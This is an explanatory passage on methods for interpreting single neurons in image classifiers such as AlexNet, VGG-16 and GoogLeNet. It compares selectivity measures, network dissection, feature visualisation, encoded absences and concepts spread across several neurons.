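A small effect from removing a neuron is harder to interpret than a large one. Suppose two neurons both respond to snow with a value of 2, and a later neuron is active if their sum exceeds 1. Removing either one leaves the later neuron active, but removing both makes it inactive. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that this happens in practice, since removing two neurons together often does more harm than the total harm from removing each alone.

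How strongly a neuron prefers one class is also a poor guide to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports little relationship between a neuron's class selectivity and the overall effect of removing it. Selectivity correlates only weakly (about −0.22) with the largest drop in performance on any single class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed selective neurons to learn the task, since a trained network may rely on them even if it could have learnt the task equally well without them.

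### An order for the tests

1. **Set aside separate test images.** Fix the label and any threshold before using them. Draw them at random from the kind of images the claim is about, and report how many show the concept, since the IoU is unreliable when few do.
2. **Cover the full activation range.** Include images on which the neuron is weakly active or silent. If labelling them all costs too much, sample the informative ones more often and correct for it with weights.
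3. **Use a score that passes both sanity tests.** Correlation suits graded activations, and the IoU or AUPRC suits a threshold condition. Report purity and the hit rate as well, because low purity suggests that the label is too narrow and a low hit rate that it is too broad.
4. **Score control labels in the same way.** Try another neuron's label, a broader term and a narrower one. Sen Sarma and colleagues found a neuron that was active on 95 per cent of the images for its label, "snowy mountain", but also on 53 per cent of the images for other labels.
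5. **Ablate the neuron if the claim is about its role in the output.** Measure every class separately on images that played no part in choosing the neuron, and compare the effect with that of removing other neurons from the same layer. If nothing changes, remove neurons with similar labels together before concluding that the network doesn't use the concept.

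## What different methods show about the same neurons

Most studies apply one method to many neurons and report an average, but checking whether the methods agree requires applying several of them to the same neuron. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) did this for thousands of neurons in AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, and concluded that none of them detects objects. Another group spent months studying ten neurons in GoogLeNet and concluded that they detect curves.

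### Five measures of selectivity

Gale and colleagues used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. They recorded 233 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and 2,738 and 2,239 neurons in the two fully connected layers that follow it, fc6 and fc7. The measures in the table below describe how selectively a neuron responds to one class. The last column applies them to "dog" in the ten images from the section on thresholds.

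| Measure | Definition | "Dog" in the ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Every image of the class activates the neuron more than any other image does | no |
| Precision | Purity of the 60 most strongly activating images | 1.00 (top two images) |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | (μ_in − μ_out) / (μ_in + μ_out), where μ_in is the mean activation for the class and μ_out the mean for all other images | 0.64 |
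| Recall with perfect precision | Share of the class's images that activate the neuron more than any image outside the class | 0.50 |
| Maximum informedness | Highest value of hit rate − false-alarm rate at any threshold | 0.83 |

The neuron does not have localist selectivity for dogs, because the cat in image 8 activates it more than two of the four dogs do. A threshold with perfect precision can therefore recall only the two dogs that activate the neuron more than the cat does. Informedness is highest for thresholds between 0.9 and 1.4, where the neuron is active on all four dogs and one of the six other images, which gives 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

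Informedness is balanced accuracy rescaled by doubling it and subtracting 1. The "airplane" neuron in VGG-16 has a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, so its informedness is 0.71.

### High and low scores for one neuron

No neuron in AlexNet's hidden layers had localist selectivity. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons had a CCMAS selectivity score above 0.9, but only 14 of them had a precision above 0.9.

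Of the 60 images that activate neuron 1199 in fc6 most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies. But a threshold just below those 60 detects only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the dataset. The neuron's activation is 0 for 72 of the monarchs. Its maximum informedness is 0.82, at a much lower threshold where it is active on most monarchs but also on a great many other images. The highest recall of any neuron with perfect precision was only 0.08, for a monarch neuron in fc7. At least one photograph of something else therefore activated that neuron more strongly than 92 per cent of the monarchs did.

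Gale and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of over 99 per cent for the neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91. This is impossible by their own definition, because the hit rate cannot exceed 1 and so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 0.09. They evidently mean the share of active images that do not show monarchs, which is 1 minus the purity. Even for that share, the figure is slightly too high. If the neuron were active for all 1,241 monarchs and for 9 per cent of the roughly 720,000 other photographs, or about 64,800, those other photographs would make up 98 per cent of the active images. The purity is low mainly because fewer than 2 in 1,000 photographs show monarchs.

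CCMAS misleads for a different reason. A neuron that is active on only one image scores a perfect 1 for that image's class, while a neuron that gives 1.0 for one class and 0.9 for everything else scores only 0.1/1.9 = 0.05, even though its strongest images all come from that class. A neuron can also score highly for more than one class. Neuron 0 in fc7 has a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its strongest images is orangutans, which make up 14 per cent of them.

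The scores were lower in the convolutional layer, where the average CCMAS was 0.49. The neuron with the highest CCMAS there reached 0.75, yet no class made up more than 5 per cent of the 100 images that activated it most. A neuron's rank depends heavily on the measure, since across all the neurons precision and CCMAS correlated at 0.38, and each correlated with maximum informedness at only about 0.15.

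### Naming the generated images

Gale and colleagues also used a learned image generator to produce 100 images for each of more than 3,000 neurons. Five or six people looked at each set and said whether the images shared an object, animal or place, and if so, which one.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | Name matches class of strongest photograph | Name matches class with highest CCMAS |
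|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The last two columns cover only the neurons with at least 80 per cent "yes" answers. About 11 neurons in the convolutional layer met this threshold. People mostly agreed on what the images showed (89.5 per cent), but the names they gave often did not match the other measures. For neuron 183, they wrote "dogs". This matched the photograph that activated the neuron most strongly, which showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

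The output layer is a useful control because its neurons have known meanings, which people usually identified. The low figures for the hidden layers are harder to interpret. Participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so even a neuron that clearly detected stripes would count against the method. Generated images can also be useful when people can't name what they show, since they helped participants in Borowski and colleagues' study predict activations.

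### Neurons that network dissection labelled "bus"

To see whether newer networks do better, Gale and colleagues turned to neurons that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They tested 7 in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, 17 in a GoogLeNet trained on Places365 and 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The test set contained 100 photographs from each ImageNet class. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 images showed buses. These are four of the neurons:

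| Network and training data | IoU for "bus" | Buses with activation above 0 | Other images with activation above 0 | Buses among the top 100 | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places365 | 0.15 | 99.0% | 49.1% | 53 | 0.82 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 0.17 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 | 0.55 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.08 | 100% | 83.4% | 58 | 0.70 |

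The neuron in the third row had the highest IoU for "bus" in its network, but none of its 100 strongest images showed a bus. The neuron in the fourth row had a lower IoU, but its 100 strongest images included more buses than those of any of the other 48 neurons. With a threshold of zero, the hit rates are nearly perfect, but the false-alarm rates are between 49 and 91 per cent. With a threshold just below the activations for its 100 strongest images, the VGG-16 neuron has a purity of 53 per cent and a hit rate of 18 per cent (53/300).

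These results count against the word "detector" more than against network dissection's measurements. An IoU above 0.04 means that a neuron's active area overlaps with buses well above chance. The new data support this, since buses activated all 49 neurons more strongly on average than other images did. Two of the weaker VGG-16 neurons each had only 12 buses in their top 100 images, but even that is 40 times what chance would give. However, readers would expect a "bus detector" to be active when there is a bus and inactive when there isn't.

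The test is also stricter than it looks. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a false alarm for a bus neuron even if it contains a bus. Network dissection matches neurons to concepts at particular positions in an image, while Gale and colleagues test whole photographs.

They accept that the choice of standard is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a neuron should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that its hit rate and purity both exceed one half. The top-100 figures are not enough to tell whether a bus neuron meets this standard, because 100 active images can include at most a third of the buses. Gale and colleagues' own explanation is that such neurons respond to unknown features weakly correlated with a class.

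### Ten neurons that respond to curves

If neurons respond to features and not to classes, a test with class labels will make them look unselective. For example, no ImageNet class consists of arcs that bulge to the upper left, so a perfect detector of such arcs would score badly on all five measures. GoogLeNet has ten neurons of roughly this kind in an early layer, 3b, each tuned to a different orientation. Researchers studied one of them, neuron 379, most closely, using four methods.

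The first method, feature visualisation, generated images that activate the neuron. Every image showed a curve of the same orientation, even when a diversity term rewarded differences between the images, so there is probably no second pattern that activates the neuron about as strongly. The images also showed opposite colours on the two sides of the curve and short lines at right angles to it. These short lines appear in other networks too, and nobody has established why.

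Photographs from the whole activation range then showed how the neuron responds below its maximum. Before the ReLU, its activation averages about −200 and is positive in only 11 per cent of cases. The strongest activations came from curves like the generated ones. Imperfect curves, such as flatter or slightly rotated ones, produced weaker activations, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees.

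Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly showed clocks, so "clock" would have been a plausible label. To check this, the researchers multiplied every activation in the layer below by its weight, which showed which neurons there had contributed to each activation. An image generated for this combination showed the arcs but not the whole clock. They also drew artificial curves, which contain no clock, and some of these raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

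Drawings also let researchers vary one property at a time. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles activated it somewhat, and rounder angles activated it more. But barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, a fragility that the photographs had not revealed.

All four approaches agree on the curve and its orientation. The evidence is weaker on how much of the neuron's activity comes from curves. One of the researchers sorted over 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves of the opposite orientation, without seeing the activations. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves. But they are so rare that most of the images he classed as curves would have activated the neuron weakly or not at all, as with the monarchs. The researchers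 did not publish a hit rate because, they argued, labelling errors among the many weak activations would dominate it. Instead, they weighted each image by its activation and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total activation.

They attribute much of the other 45 per cent to faint curves that the labeller missed but the generated images for the layer below made visible. This is plausible, but those images come from the neuron's own inputs, some of which respond to curves themselves, so the images may show a curve where an independent observer would see none. The artificial curves are better evidence because the person who draws them decides what they contain.

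The researchers chose curves partly because they are easy to draw, and other neurons are harder to study with drawings. In the next layer, neuron 406 seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles, which made no sense from the drawings alone. Photographs showed that the neuron was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

### Neurons activated by what is missing

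The most negative activations of neuron 379 came from curves of the wrong orientation, so the neuron's activity depends partly on the absence of such curves. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in an image if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation.

A neuron needs two things for this, a negative weight for the concept and some other source of positive activation. Suppose a neuron computes

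ReLU(5 × red fur − 4 × spaniel's snout)

where both inputs are 0 or 1. It gives 5 for red fur alone, 1 for red fur with a spaniel's snout, and 0 for the snout alone. Its strongest images all show red fur without a spaniel's snout, and so will any image generated to maximise it. A label based on either would be "red fur". Network dissection would agree, and nobody would learn about the snout, which accounts for the difference between 5 and 1.

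Hesse and colleagues suggest reversing the search, by generating or collecting images that minimise the activation before the ReLU. To test whether the patterns found in this way matter in ordinary photographs, they took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a network's final layer before the classifier. They then pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner of each. These are the average activations:

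| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches reduced the activation by 68 per cent in VGG19, a deeper version of VGG-16, and by 83 per cent in ResNet-50. The random patches had little effect, so the drop does not come simply from altering the photograph.

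In the formulas of Mu and Andreas, "NOT blue" means that the neuron's active area rarely overlaps with blue pixels, not that blue suppresses the neuron. Hesse and colleagues tested for suppression by pasting in the concepts that followed a NOT, and the activation fell no further than with random patches.

The definition of an encoded absence is so broad that nearly any neuron with a negative weight meets it for some pattern. Whether people can name the suppressing patterns is a more interesting question, and the evidence that they can consists of examples. One neuron that is important for recognising Border Collies was least active on patches showing Leonbergers, another breed of dog. Hesse and colleagues report finding this combination of a class and its close relatives repeatedly, but they did not count how often it occurs.

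Overlooking the absence of a feature can have practical consequences. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it. They applied a standard correction to reduce the network's use of the patch as evidence for "benign". When they then put patches beside the malignant lesions instead, the network classified only 17 per cent of those lesions correctly, apparently because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Correcting for the absence as well raised this to 43 per cent.

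### Concepts spread over several neurons

A different problem arises when no single neuron matches a concept well but several do so together. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, start from the concept instead of the neuron. They binarise all the neurons in a layer at their top 0.5 per cent of positions and learn a weight for each. A position counts as showing the concept if

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … > 0

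where b₁ is the binarised activation of neuron 1, and so on. For example, "dog" might have a weight of 2 for a neuron that responds to animals' legs and −3 for one that responds to horses. Legs alone give 2, so the position counts as dog, but if the horse neuron is active as well, the sum is −1 and the position doesn't count. Neither neuron is a dog detector, and the second helps only through its negative weight.

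On images not used for learning the weights, weighted combinations of neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet outlined 75.7 per cent of concepts at least as well as the best single neuron did, and 91.6 per cent in the first layer. Across the networks trained with labels, the average score was two to four times as high with combinations as with single neurons. The failures mostly involved very small objects or concepts with few examples. Combinations needed only some of a layer's neurons to outline concepts well, and performance peaked with 8 neurons for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

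Fong and Vedaldi also looked at how well the best single neuron for a concept performs on individual images. The best neuron for "dog" had an IoU of zero on many pictures of dogs, often because no activation exceeded the threshold. The IoU over the whole dataset does not show these failures. It was also common for several concepts to share a neuron. One neuron in the last convolutional layer seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

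Single neurons are still informative despite these results. In the last convolutional layer, a neuron's own IoU for a concept correlated significantly with its weight in the combination for 82 per cent of concepts, counting negative weights as zero. But finding the best way to detect dogs in a layer is a different task from finding the best description of one neuron, and a neuron that contributes a little to forty concepts has no good one-word label.

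Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, go further and argue that neurons are the wrong units to explain in AlexNet. They compare neurons with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. The first component is the mixture whose activation varies most across images, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. Participants in a user study also found the most important components easier to interpret than the most important neurons.

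Dey and colleagues also point out that a few components account for much of the variation in a layer. This is true by construction, because no other set of the same number of directions can account for more. The ablation and the user study do test the argument, but they do not contradict the rotation test, which used random mixtures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) clustered activations and found mixtures that scored higher than single neurons on an automatic index of interpretability. Single neurons can therefore be more interpretable than random mixtures but less interpretable than well-chosen ones.

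### The methods side by side

Some of the weaknesses in the table below apply to whole studies as well as single neurons. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* points out that a high threshold can make an entire layer seem uninterpretable even when its weaker activations follow clear concepts. Labelled concepts may also be ones the network could not have learnt. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found that these concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain, and that people can make practical use of explanations with at most about 32 concepts.

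| Method | What it needs | Activations it looks at | What it reveals | What it misses | How its typical error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rules | Recorded activations, a threshold, and conditions on pixels or other neurons | All, but only as above or below the threshold | Which combinations of conditions make the neuron active | Differences in strength, and what the conditions mean | The rule changes with a small change in threshold, or disagrees with the neuron on new images |
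| Average maps | Activation maps for a chosen set of images | All in the set, merged into a mean | Preferred positions and border effects | Separate patterns and rare strong responses | The standard deviation is high, or clusters of maps look different from their average |
| Network dissection | Images with outlined concepts | Usually the top 0.5 or 1 per cent of positions | Which labelled concept overlaps best with the active area | Unlabelled concepts, weaker activations and suppressing patterns | Much of the active area lies outside the concept, or many images of the concept contain no active position |
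| Feature visualisation | The network's weights, but no photographs | The maximum, or the minimum if reversed | A pattern that is enough to activate the neuron strongly | Ordinary activations, and how often the pattern occurs | The picture changes with the penalty, or shows something that the strongest photographs do not |
| Text descriptions | Images, and a word list or a language model | Mostly the strongest | Concepts that nobody has outlined | Positions, weaker activations and suppressing patterns | The label sounds right, but images without the concept activate the neuron just as often |
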